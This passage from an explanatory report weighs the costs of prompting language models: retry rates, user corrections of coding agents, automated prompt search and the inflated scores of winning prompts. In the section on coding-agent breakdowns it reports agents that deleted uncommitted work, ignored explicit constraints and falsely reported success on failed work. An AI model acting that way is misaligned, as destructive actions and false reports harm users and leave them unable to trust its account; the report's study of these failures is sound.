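A failure helps her more if it shows her what the prompt left out. Suppose her first prompt has a 30% chance of success, and seeing the promised refund reminds her to add the rule about repairers, which raises the chance to 80%. Her expected time is 2 + 0.7 × 2.5, or 3.75 minutes, compared with 6.7 if the chance stayed at 30%. Even if she needs an extra minute to work out what went wrong, the expected time is about 4.5 minutes.

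### Errors that get past the check

The model also depends on her noticing every bad draft. Suppose each try has an even chance of success, but she accepts one bad draft in five by mistake. She then accepts 60% of drafts and finishes in 3.3 minutes on average instead of four. Careless checking makes prompting look faster, but one in six letters she sends will be wrong.

If a wrong letter takes 30 minutes to fix, her expected time rises to 8.3 minutes. Spending four minutes on each try and catching every error would be slightly better, at eight minutes.

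The risk also grows with each failure, because repeated failures suggest that the model is bad at the task. Under the uniform prior, a draft she accepts on the first try has a one in six chance of being wrong. If she rejects four drafts and accepts the fifth, the chance is one in two. These figures assume that she hasn't improved the prompt between tries. If she has only been rewording it, she should check a draft that looks right after several failures more carefully than one that looks right on the first try.

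### How often people try again

Programmers at Google often repeat a request to an AI coding tool without changing a word. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) studied Transform Code, a feature of Google's internal code editor. A developer selects some code and types a short instruction, such as "simplify this", and the tool proposes a change that the developer can accept or reject. The researchers used four weeks of logs from January and February 2025 and included only developers who had used the feature at least 24 times.

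Out of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7% repeated the previous prompt exactly, within ten minutes and on nearly the same lines of code. In rare cases, a developer repeated a prompt as many as 13 times. This can be sensible when a retry is quick. The tool has a retry button, and if retrying and checking the result takes ten seconds while making the edit by hand takes two minutes, another try saves time on average as long as it has more than a one in twelve chance of working.

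Nam and colleagues also looked at what developers did next in the same part of the code, within ten minutes of rejecting a proposal. In 33.5% of cases they started typing, and in 24.3% they sent another request. Of those who asked again, 22.2% then made yet another request. After accepting a proposal, developers next deleted something in 32.9% of cases and typed something in 28.7%, so counting only repeated requests would miss much of the time people spend on repairs.

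Follow-ups were more common among students using ChatGPT. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked students to submit conversations they considered worth reflecting on, and to say what they had wanted and how it had gone. Of the 194 conversations analysed, 61.5% contained at least one follow-up prompt. The figure was 80% for programming and 31% for brainstorming. Not every follow-up was a repair, since a student who is happy with an answer may just ask the next question.

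Coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, involve longer exchanges. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. The researchers compared several language models' labels with those of human experts, then had a model label the users' messages. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

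Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a stricter definition. They combined an earlier release of the SWE-chat data with a larger set of public logs, totaling 20,574 sessions up to April 2026. They counted a breakdown only if the developer objected in the conversation and a second automated check confirmed the evidence, and they counted it once however many messages it took to sort out. They found 16,118 breakdowns, with 0.13 per user message in code editor sessions and 0.05 in command-line sessions.

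The difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap between these rates and the 45.7% in SWE-chat. For example, three messages about one bug count as three instances of pushback but only one breakdown. Many of the corrections may also be refinements to acceptable work, so friction in half of all turns doesn't mean that half of the work is wasted. A language model rated 87.5% of the SWE-chat sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, and human raters gave similar scores to a sample.

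About 90% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven cases caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in one of them an agent deleted uncommitted work. The researchers could see a resolution in only 9% of cases, nearly always after the developer had objected.

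The rate of breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models are a likely reason, but part of the fall may have come from command-line sessions, which have fewer breakdowns per message and made up more of the later data. A growing share of the remaining breakdowns involved agents that ignored an explicit constraint or reported success when the work had failed. False reports of success make checking more important, because the user can't rely on the agent's account.

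### How much time the loop takes

The longest sessions reported here come from IBM. In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) analysed three weeks of logs (late August to September 2023) from an internal platform where staff could try prompts on various models. To see how people revise prompts, they selected sessions with at least 20 prompts, most of them edited. After a random draw and some exclusions, 57 sessions remained.

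The average session lasted 43 minutes, and the average time between prompts, including the model's response time, was 47 seconds. A session ended only after a break of at least 20 minutes, so its length includes shorter pauses. These figures come from people who were deliberately working on a prompt, often for repeated use, with models as old as Llama 2. They are weak evidence of how long an ordinary chat request takes.

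A trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured some of the steps in the trial-and-error loop separately. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. They then labelled screen recordings by activity, including writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it.

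In 44 recordings of tasks with AI allowed, programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour task, about the average length, that is 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. They also spent time writing prompts, but less time writing code and looking up information. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's proposals. After a rejection, some tried a different prompt and others gave up. One programmer reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it and doing the work himself.

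In a study by Becker and colleagues, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge time this badly will also find it hard to know when to stop prompting. The study lists overoptimism as one likely cause of the slowdown, along with the AI's unreliability and the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects. The 19% is the overall effect of having AI available, so it doesn't measure the time lost to prompting alone.

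The programmers in that trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%. METR believes the true saving is probably greater, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

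The follow-up also had trouble measuring time, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to report how long a task had taken. These programmers may lose little time to a long wait, and most of the time they lose to a failed try goes to checking and diagnosis. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents gave a median estimate of a threefold speed-up for themselves, but the original trial is a reason to treat such estimates with caution.

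In the SWE-chat data, sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 lines that the developer kept, compared with 5.5 minutes when both wrote some of it. Only 59.4% of all agent-written code ended up in the developers' saved work. Tasks weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so developers may have delegated different kinds of work. A discarded draft can also help a developer see what she wants.

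### Whether more rounds improve the result

In the student conversations, extra rounds were associated with failure. Ojewale and colleagues counted a conversation as failed only if the student's rating or comments indicated that the goal had not been met. By that standard, 30% of conversations with follow-ups failed, compared with 12% of those with a single prompt. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, while successful ones averaged 3.1.

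This doesn't mean that follow-ups cause failure, because students who get a good answer straight away don't need to continue, so harder tasks end up with more messages. Failed exchanges still take effort, and one student stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another complained that the model supplied completely new commands when the old ones only needed adjusting, and eventually switched to a different programming language.

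Some students also accepted outputs they knew to be unreliable. One sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation four out of five, while noting that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time. Other students presumably missed errors, so the true failure rate may be higher than the 23% that Ojewale and colleagues report. The students also chose which conversations to submit, and they may have picked unusually good or bad ones.

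An experiment can avoid the problem of harder tasks getting more rounds by deciding at random who may revise. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people use Claude Sonnet 5 to build a small app that would help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on their phones. Half of them could ask for up to three revisions. The model also received personal information about half of the people who could revise and half of those who couldn't. Another 60 people received a standard app without any AI.

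Letting participants revise the app lengthened sessions but didn't improve any of the outcomes, which included satisfaction, a sense of ownership and the intention to change. The median session lasted 28.4 minutes with revisions and 19.8 without them. When the model had personal information, the medians were 32.4 and 21.2 minutes. Participants made about two revision requests each, and writing the app the first time took a median of 200 seconds. If each revision took as long, waiting would account for about seven of the extra nine to eleven minutes.

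The tool's design explains at least part of this disappointing result. Each revision rebuilt the whole app from the original plan and the latest request, without the current version or any earlier requests. A participant who asked for a larger button and then for a different colour could lose the larger button. Some participants complained that revisions ignored their requests or discarded things they liked, and one preferred the second version to the final one. Revising should work better in an ordinary chat, where the previous draft stays in the model's context and the user can return to it.

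Participants who made more revisions were less satisfied. The average rating was 5.0 out of 7 after one revision, 4.8 after two and 3.7 after three. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people with a poor first app had more reason to keep revising, so this does not show that revising lowers satisfaction. The random comparison is stronger evidence, but with 60 people in each group it could detect only medium-sized effects, so revising may still have a small benefit.

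### Rewording and other reasons for another prompt

Prompt sensitivity causes only some of these extra rounds. People also send another prompt because the last one left something out, because they changed their minds, or because the model made a mistake that no equivalent wording would have prevented. The table gives the nearest figure for each reason. These figures count different things, so they can't be added or compared.

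| Reason | Example from the employee's letter | Nearest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again unchanged | She resends the same prompt | 7% of requests at Google (Nam and colleagues) |
| Rewording | "Write a friendly reply" becomes "Reply in a warm tone" | 602 of 1,745 edit labels at IBM (Desmond and Brachman) |
| Adding information | She adds that the shop sends a repairer first | 479 of 1,745 edit labels at IBM (Desmond and Brachman) |
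| Changing her mind | She asks for a phone script instead | The main pattern in 5% to 8% of coding sessions (Baumann and colleagues) |
| Correcting the model | She points out that the draft ignores the rule about repairers | 36% of coding-agent breakdowns involved a clear instruction that the agent failed to follow (Tang and colleagues) |

Rewording was the most common kind of edit at IBM. Desmond and Brachman labelled 1,523 edits, some with more than one label, and 602 of the labels marked changes that kept the same or a similar meaning. At 47 seconds each, those edits would take just under eight hours in total, or about eight minutes per session.

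That is a very rough estimate of the time spent on rewording, and the time lost to prompt sensitivity may be very different. Many of the rewordings happened alongside other edits that people would have made anyway. People also reword prompts when it makes no difference. Even if wording had no effect on a model's output, users who didn't realise this could still spend eight minutes a session rewording prompts.

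The IBM users often made it hard to tell which edits helped. In 22% of cases they made several edits before running the prompt again, and one edit in five came with a change of model or another setting. They later undid or repeated 11% of their edits. Some of these reversals were probably reactions to chance, since a good edit can still produce a bad output on a given run. Testing one change at a time, and running it more than once, would have taken more runs per change, but the users would have learned more from each failure.

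Many of the additions were not repairs either. People edited the context, which included examples, documents and questions, more than any other part of the prompt. Someone who swaps in a new document may be testing whether a prompt works on other material.

Nam and colleagues compared unsatisfactory proposals from a coding tool at Google with the code developers had wanted, which they took from later versions of the file or from feedback. The prompts often lacked specific details, a plan for the change, its exact location, background about the rest of the code, or the purpose of the change. One developer wrote "Simplify this" and wanted a more compact version that behaved the same, but the tool shortened the code in a way that changed what it did.

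When the researchers used the desired code to improve the prompts, about 60% of the unsatisfactory proposals became equivalent to that code. Real developers don't have the finished code to work from, so they would probably fix fewer by writing better prompts. The other 40% did not become equivalent, which suggests that even a very good prompt would not have fixed many of the failures. The researchers also built a tool that fills in missing information automatically.

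Tang and colleagues attribute a smaller share of breakdowns, 15%, to vague or incomplete instructions. In one case, a developer asked for pagination and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled, instead of separate pages to click through. The share may be higher, since the researchers could not determine the cause of another 27%. Their automated labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

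Supplying missing information later may not fully make up for leaving it out at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gives coding agents programming tasks through a simulated user, who begins with incomplete instructions and adds requirements and criticism as the work proceeds. The final test is the same as in the original tasks, where the agent has full instructions from the start. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks with the simulated user, even though they exchanged more messages and used more tokens. If the same is true of office work, the employee should take a minute to list the shop's rules before her first prompt rather than add them one by one.

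That advice works only for rules she knows she needs. The refund in the first draft may have reminded her about repairers, and people often discover what they want by seeing a result they don't want. Agents could help by asking for clarification, but Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to do so. Azzopardi and colleagues' model suggests that a question is worth asking only if the answer improves the next output enough to justify the time it takes.

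None of these studies isolates how much time users lose to wording alone. To measure that, researchers would have to give people the same task and information and randomly assign them starting prompts that differ only in phrasing. They would need to run each prompt several times to separate the effect of wording from random variation in the output, and to record the time until each person had a correct result, not just one they would accept. A comparison group whose starting prompts all worked equally well would show how much time people spend rewording when it can't help.

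## Automated prompt search and the error in picking the best prompt

Software can do much of the rewording and testing of prompts that people otherwise do by hand. Given examples with known right answers, such as complaints that staff have already labelled, it tests many prompts and returns the one with the best score. Such a search often costs only a few dollars. But the best score is usually higher than the prompt would get on new examples, and the same is true when a person picks the best of several prompts by hand.

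### The basic method

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, gave an early, clear statement of the method. Their program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), works like this:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads a few inputs with their right answers and writes instructions that could have produced them. APE collects 50 by default.
2. **Score.** A model follows each instruction on a random subset of the examples, and the software counts the right answers.
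3. **Keep.** The software keeps the instructions with the highest scores.
4. **Vary.** A language model rewrites these instructions without changing their meaning.
5. **Repeat.** The software goes back to step 2, and at the end it returns the instruction with the best score on all the examples.

On 24 simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones. More candidates improved the results, but with diminishing returns. The quality of the candidates stopped rising after about three rounds, and the best instruction often stayed the same from round to round. Zhou and colleagues therefore left steps 4 and 5 out of their default version.

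APE rewrites prompts without using the mistakes they cause. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023) introduced PE2, a program that shows the rewriting model some examples the current prompt got wrong and asks it whether the prompt describes the task correctly. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the starting prompt "Let's think step by step" got 86.0% right. Repeated paraphrasing in the style of APE produced a prompt that got 88.5% right, and PE2 produced one that got 92.3% right. PE2's scores tended to level off after three rounds.

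One PE2 search took about 90 minutes and cost about $25 with GPT-4 as the rewriting model. Cheaper models later reduced the cost to about $3.

A search that picks the prompt with the highest score can choose a wrong instruction over the right one. In one test, PE2 had to work out from examples that the sums were in base 8, where 5 + 6 is written 13. It instead came up with this rule: add the numbers as usual, then add 2 if both are below 50 and 22 otherwise. The rule gives 13 for 5 + 6, but it also gives 5 instead of 3 for 1 + 2. Prompts with shortcuts like this got 37% of the test sums right, compared with 28% for optimised prompts that specified base 8.

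### GEPA, step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that is now one of several search tools in DSPy, a programming framework for building software on language models. To use it on her complaint template, the employee would supply a starting prompt and two sets of labelled complaints, one for feedback and one for validation. The software then does the following:

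1. It scores the starting prompt on every validation complaint and puts it in a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three feedback complaints.
3. It gives a language model the prompt, the answers, the scores and any written comments, such as "This should be high because water is still leaking". The model writes a revised prompt.
4. It runs the revised prompt on the same three complaints and discards it if the score has not improved.
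5. If the score has improved, it scores the revised prompt on every validation complaint and adds it to the pool.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 2, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation complaint and drops any prompt that another one equals or beats on every complaint. It then draws from the rest at random, favouring prompts that come top on many complaints. This means a prompt with a lower average can still be chosen. Suppose Prompt A gets 80% of the validation complaints right and Prompt B gets 70%, but only B handles gas leaks correctly. If the software always revised A, it would lose B's instructions for gas leaks. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the software always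 revised the best prompt.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, an older DSPy tool that searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples, reached 58.7. GEPA's searches cost $86 in total, or about $14 per benchmark, and used most of their test runs to score candidates on the validation sets.

The starting prompts were very bare, however. One contained only an instruction to write a search query based on a question and a summary. GEPA's version added that the first search had already found some documents and that the new query should target the missing ones. A person who knew the task could have included those details from the start, so much of the gain probably came from completing an underspecified prompt.

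Agrawal and colleagues also used the search to find additions that make a prompt worse. A few lines of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. Because the researchers were searching for the worst case, this result does not show how often ordinary irrelevant text lowers accuracy this much.

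### What a search costs

If a search tests $K$ prompts on $n$ examples in each of $R$ rounds, the cost of the test runs is

$$K \times n \times R \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens per call and $p$ is the price per token, for input and output separately.

Suppose the employee tests 10 prompts on 100 complaints in each of three rounds, for a total of 3,000 calls. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) lists a price for GPT-5.6 Luna of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. In the paper's tests, the model averaged 426 input tokens and 1,529 output tokens per call. At those prices and token counts, each call costs $0.00192 and her search costs $5.76.

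Output tokens account for 96% of that, and most of them are probably reasoning. If the model replied with only a label of about 12 tokens, the whole search would cost 30 cents. Rewriting the prompts adds to the cost, but it takes only about 30 calls. Labelling 100 complaints at half a minute each would take staff 50 minutes, which probably costs more than the computing.

These figures are in line with what researchers have spent. Lesort and colleagues spent around $800 on 141 searches, including the evaluations, which is less than $6 per search.

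A longer prompt also costs more with each use. GEPA's best chess prompts averaged between 2,100 and 3,600 characters, very roughly 500 to 900 tokens. At Luna's price, 700 extra input tokens add 14 cents per thousand uses. That is negligible for a shop with 400 complaints a week, but a company with a million requests a day would pay an extra $140 a day.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the employee tests ten prompts on 20 complaints, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Some prompts will score 60% by bad luck and others 80% or more by good luck. If she keeps the prompt with the highest score, that score will nearly always be higher than the prompt's true accuracy. The difference between the two is the selection error.

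If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected score of the best of $K$ equally good prompts is

$$p + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten prompts $\kappa_K$ is 1.54, so the winner's expected score is 70 + 1.54 × 10.2, or about 86%. With 500 complaints the excess falls to about 3 points.

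| Prompts tested | $\kappa_K$ | Winner's score, 20 examples | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 81% | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86% | 77% | 73% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 93% | 80% | 75% |

The normal approximation is slightly too high for 20 examples. The exact figures are 85% for ten prompts and 91% for fifty.

In practice she would test all ten prompts on the same 20 complaints, which makes the excess smaller. As in her pilot test, only the complaints on which the prompts disagree affect the comparison. If these make up a share $q$, the difference between the scores of two equally good prompts has a variance of $q/n$. Half of that belongs to each prompt, and the expected excess becomes

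$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

With 10% disagreement, the winner's expected score on 20 complaints is 78% instead of 86%, and on 500 complaints it is 71.5%. All ten scores could still be too high if the 20 complaints happened to be easy.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so a search does tend to find a better one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much of the winner's lead is real. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is

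$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Suppose ten prompts average 70% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. With independent errors, the expected results are:

| Examples | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 500 | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

With a perfect test, the employee would find a prompt 4.6 points better than the average. With only 20 examples, the employee gets an inflated score and misses most of that improvement.

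Someone who keeps the first wording that works makes the same mistake with a test of one example. Suppose, as before, that half of all wordings succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30%. After one success, there is a 75% chance that the employee has found a good wording. It worked the one time she tried it, but she should expect it to work only 75% of the time in future. If every wording had the same chance of success, she would learn nothing about the wording from her success, yet she might still copy a lucky phrase into every later prompt.

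### Scoring the winner on new examples

The employee can correct the estimate with a held-out test set. She sets aside some labelled complaints, chooses a prompt using the rest, and then scores only that prompt on the held-out complaints. If all ten prompts have a true accuracy of 70%, the chosen prompt's expected score on 100 held-out complaints is 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 points.

A held-out set is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the examples. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to report its performance. If the employee dislikes the held-out score and tries other prompts until one does better, she has used that set to choose a prompt and needs new complaints for the final score.

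Hu and Tang measured the selection error in practice. They ran GEPA with the small model Qwen3.5-4B and 16 validation examples, then scored the starting prompt and the winning prompt on 600 held-out examples. TREC is a set of questions to sort by type. Banking77 is a set of bank customers' requests and closely resembles the employee's task.

| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on held-out examples |
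|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation examples, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

The larger validation sets did not lead GEPA to better prompts, though. When Hu and Tang gave it a larger budget, the held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation examples and 19.0 with 256. This is probably because each candidate takes fewer evaluations to test on a small set, so the same budget produced a pool of 91 prompts instead of 9. MIPROv2, however, tested a similar set of instructions either way and gained more with 256 examples (11.4 points, compared with 5.8). A small validation set can therefore be good enough for a search, but the score it produces is not a reliable estimate of the prompt's performance.

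Hu and Tang also tried a small held-out set in a simpler search, in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own instruction. They scored only the starting and final prompts on 64 new examples, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That is still too much error to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred examples.

Someone with no held-out examples can still compare the best prompt's gain with what chance would produce. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the best of nine prompts gained 1.3 points on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. This was less than the 2.6 points that the best of nine equally good prompts would typically gain by luck. A gain of 6.0 points on a set of maths problems was larger than 95% of chance results, and 4.4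 points of it carried over to new problems.

Noisy scoring increases selection error. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks and an LLM judge whose scores varied between runs, and it warns that the winning prompt's score is inflated. Scoring each answer several times would reduce the error caused by the judge's variation.

### Optimised prompts against complete instructions

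Most studies start from a very short prompt, so they show that a search can improve a poor instruction. The employee is asking whether a search can improve a prompt that already states the task, the labels and what the labels mean.

In the closest test, Hu and Tang started from prompts that earlier searches had already improved. The table gives the gain in points on the validation set, followed by the real gain on held-out examples.

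| Search | Validation examples | TREC | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rewriting | 16 | 12.5, really −2.2 | 14.1, really 0.0 |
| Simple rewriting | 256 | 5.4, really 4.3 | 3.3, really 1.8 |
| GEPA | 16 | 25.0, really 1.6 | 25.0, really 4.1 |
| GEPA | 256 | 3.0, really 0.8 | 3.7, really 1.9 |

The real gains are small, at most 4.3 points. When the simple search started from a one-sentence prompt instead, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, nearly all of it in the first round of rewriting. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing a decent instruction once. These tests used a small model, and software had written the good starting prompts, so a person's complete instruction might leave more or less room for improvement.

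Lesort and colleagues tested six DSPy tools on eight models. Each model had to find the best moves in 559 chess puzzles, and the starting prompt simply asked for the single best move. The table shows the average accuracy for each model's best and worst tool.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best tool | Worst tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
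| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.7% | 23.2% |

Only the first four models had statistically significant gains. For GPT-5.6 Luna, no tool found a better prompt, and one tool that added worked examples lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points. The "best tool" column also has some selection error, because it takes the highest of up to six test scores. Still, 14 of the 47 comparisons were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. Three of the improved models also played against a chess program, and their moves were not clearly better despite their higher puzzle scores.

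The best evidence for searching comes from an older experiment by Ye and colleagues. They used PE2 to revise a prompt of over 5,000 tokens that experienced engineers had written for a commercial product. The prompt's F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, rose by 8 points. But the test examples came from errors that users had reported. If the original prompt had caused those errors, almost any revision would look better on them, even one that broke cases that used to work. The test set was also small, about a quarter of some 150 examples.

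None of these studies compares an optimised prompt with a plain, complete instruction on one of today's strongest models. On the available evidence, the employee should first write out the task and define the labels, then run a search only if she has enough labelled complaints to confirm a gain of a few points.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Prompts optimised for one model sometimes help another. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA had found using GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the 9.0 points came from HotpotQA, where the starting prompt had left out a lot of information about the task. Such information should be useful to any model, so it is not surprising that it carried over.

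Ye and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they moved short prompts for maths problems between models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, "Let's think step by step" beat all the optimised versions. They had limited prompt length and suggest that longer prompts might transfer better.

In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues took prompts found by searching on one model and tested them on other models. Across 49 such pairings, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt found on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that gained the most from its own prompt, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt found on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any tool had achieved by searching on DeepSeek itself.

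A prompt used with another model is therefore worth including among the candidates, but its score on the old model poorly predicts its score on the new one. Anyone who changes models has to test the prompt again.

### Weighing accuracy against tokens

A more accurate prompt may use more tokens. McDonald, Colosimo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Afford The Perfect Prompt?*, combine the two in the Economical Prompting Index:

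$$\text{EPI} = A\,e^{-CT}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy, $T$ is the number of tokens per question, and $C$ is how much the user cares about cost. When $C$ is 0, the index equals the accuracy. McDonald and colleagues suggest a $C$ of 0.00025 for a company with ample resources, 0.0005 for typical commercial use and 0.001 where resources are tight.

They tested several prompting methods on ten models from 2024 or earlier. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step, and self-consistency collects several reasoned answers and takes the most common one. The average results on GSM8K give these values:

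| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | EPI at 0.00025 | EPI at 0.0005 | EPI at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.86 | 218 | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.692 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.89 | 257 | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | 0.95 | 773 | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.439 |

Chain-of-thought beats the plain prompt until $C$ reaches about 0.0009. Self-consistency comes last in all three columns despite having the highest accuracy.

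That ranking makes little sense at current prices. Self-consistency uses 516 extra tokens per question, which would cost about $0.0006 on GPT-5.6 Luna even if they were all output tokens. It would prevent six errors in every hundred questions, so it would save money if an error cost more than about one cent. The index also counts input and output tokens equally, though Luna's output tokens cost six times as much, and it leaves out the cost of errors to the user.

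The employee would do better to add up the cost of each complaint in money: the price of the tokens, plus the chance of a wrong label times the cost of fixing it, plus a share of the cost of the search. Suppose the search costs $5.76, labelling the examples costs another $17 of staff time, and she uses the prompt on 400 complaints a week for a year. The search and labelling then cost about a tenth of a cent per complaint. If a wrong label costs 50 cents to fix, they pay for themselves once the search raises accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. A held-out test on 100 complaints is too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

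## What organisations spend on keeping prompts working

The shop's search costs a tenth of a cent per complaint only if nobody has to touch the prompt again that year. But the company behind the model may replace it, or the shop may change its rules about which complaints are urgent, and then somebody has to re-test the template and perhaps repair it. If finding the prompt costs $F$, each later change costs $U$, and $N$ uses share the total, the cost per use after $m$ changes is

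$$\frac{F+mU}{N}$$

Suppose a company develops one template for a job that comes up 100,000 times, and five changes follow. The table compares this with 500 employees doing the same jobs using prompts they each found themselves.

| | One shared template | 500 private prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the prompt ($F$) | 40 hours | 2 hours each |
| Each change ($U$) | 8 hours | 30 minutes each |
| Uses per prompt ($N$) | 100,000 | 200 |
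| Total after five changes | 80 hours | 2,250 hours |
| Cost per use | 2.9 seconds | 81 seconds |

The private prompts take 28 times as much work per use, although each one gets only a twentieth of the initial effort. The company is also less likely to notice this work, because 4.5 hours per employee would be spread across ordinary working days, whereas 80 hours would appear in a project plan.

A shared template spreads its cost across many employees, but its faults can affect all of their results, whereas a bad private prompt can spoil at most 200. Sharing also works only if the jobs are similar. If most employees have to rewrite the template before they can use it, the company pays for both the template and the individual prompts.

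Over time $F$ matters less, but $U$ recurs with each change. If a template gets $n$ uses between changes, the time spent on it per use approaches $U/n$. For the shared template, that is 8 hours over 20,000 uses, or 1.4 seconds per use. For a prompt that one person uses five times a week and spends half an hour repairing every six months, it is 14 seconds.

These hours are invented for the example. There is better evidence about what people change in their prompts than about how long the changes take.

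### What developers change

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tracked prompts in 243 open-source projects on GitHub, a site that stores code and its change history. They chose projects with at least 50 stars (users' marks of interest), ten contributors and six months of activity. They compared successive versions up to August 2024 and found 1,262 changed prompts, some with more than one edit. Two of the researchers labelled the edits by hand.

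| Kind of edit | Share of 1,463 edits |
|---|---|
| Adding a component, such as an instruction or example | 30.1% |
| Changing the meaning of an existing component | 25.5% |
| Rephrasing | 17.4% |
| Removing a component | 8.8% |
| Changing the layout | 7.9% |
| Correcting spelling or grammar | 4.9% |
| Replacing text with a variable | 2.3% |
| Reordering | 2.0% |
| Unclear | 1.1% |

Rephrasing, layout changes, corrections and reordering, which don't change a prompt's meaning, make up 32% of the edits. Rewording had a similar share in the IBM logs. Prompt sensitivity can't be the reason for all of these edits, because programmers also tidy text to make it readable. Most of the remaining edits changed what the prompt asked for, usually by adding or altering instructions and constraints. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since the two researchers reached only 65% agreement on a trial sample.

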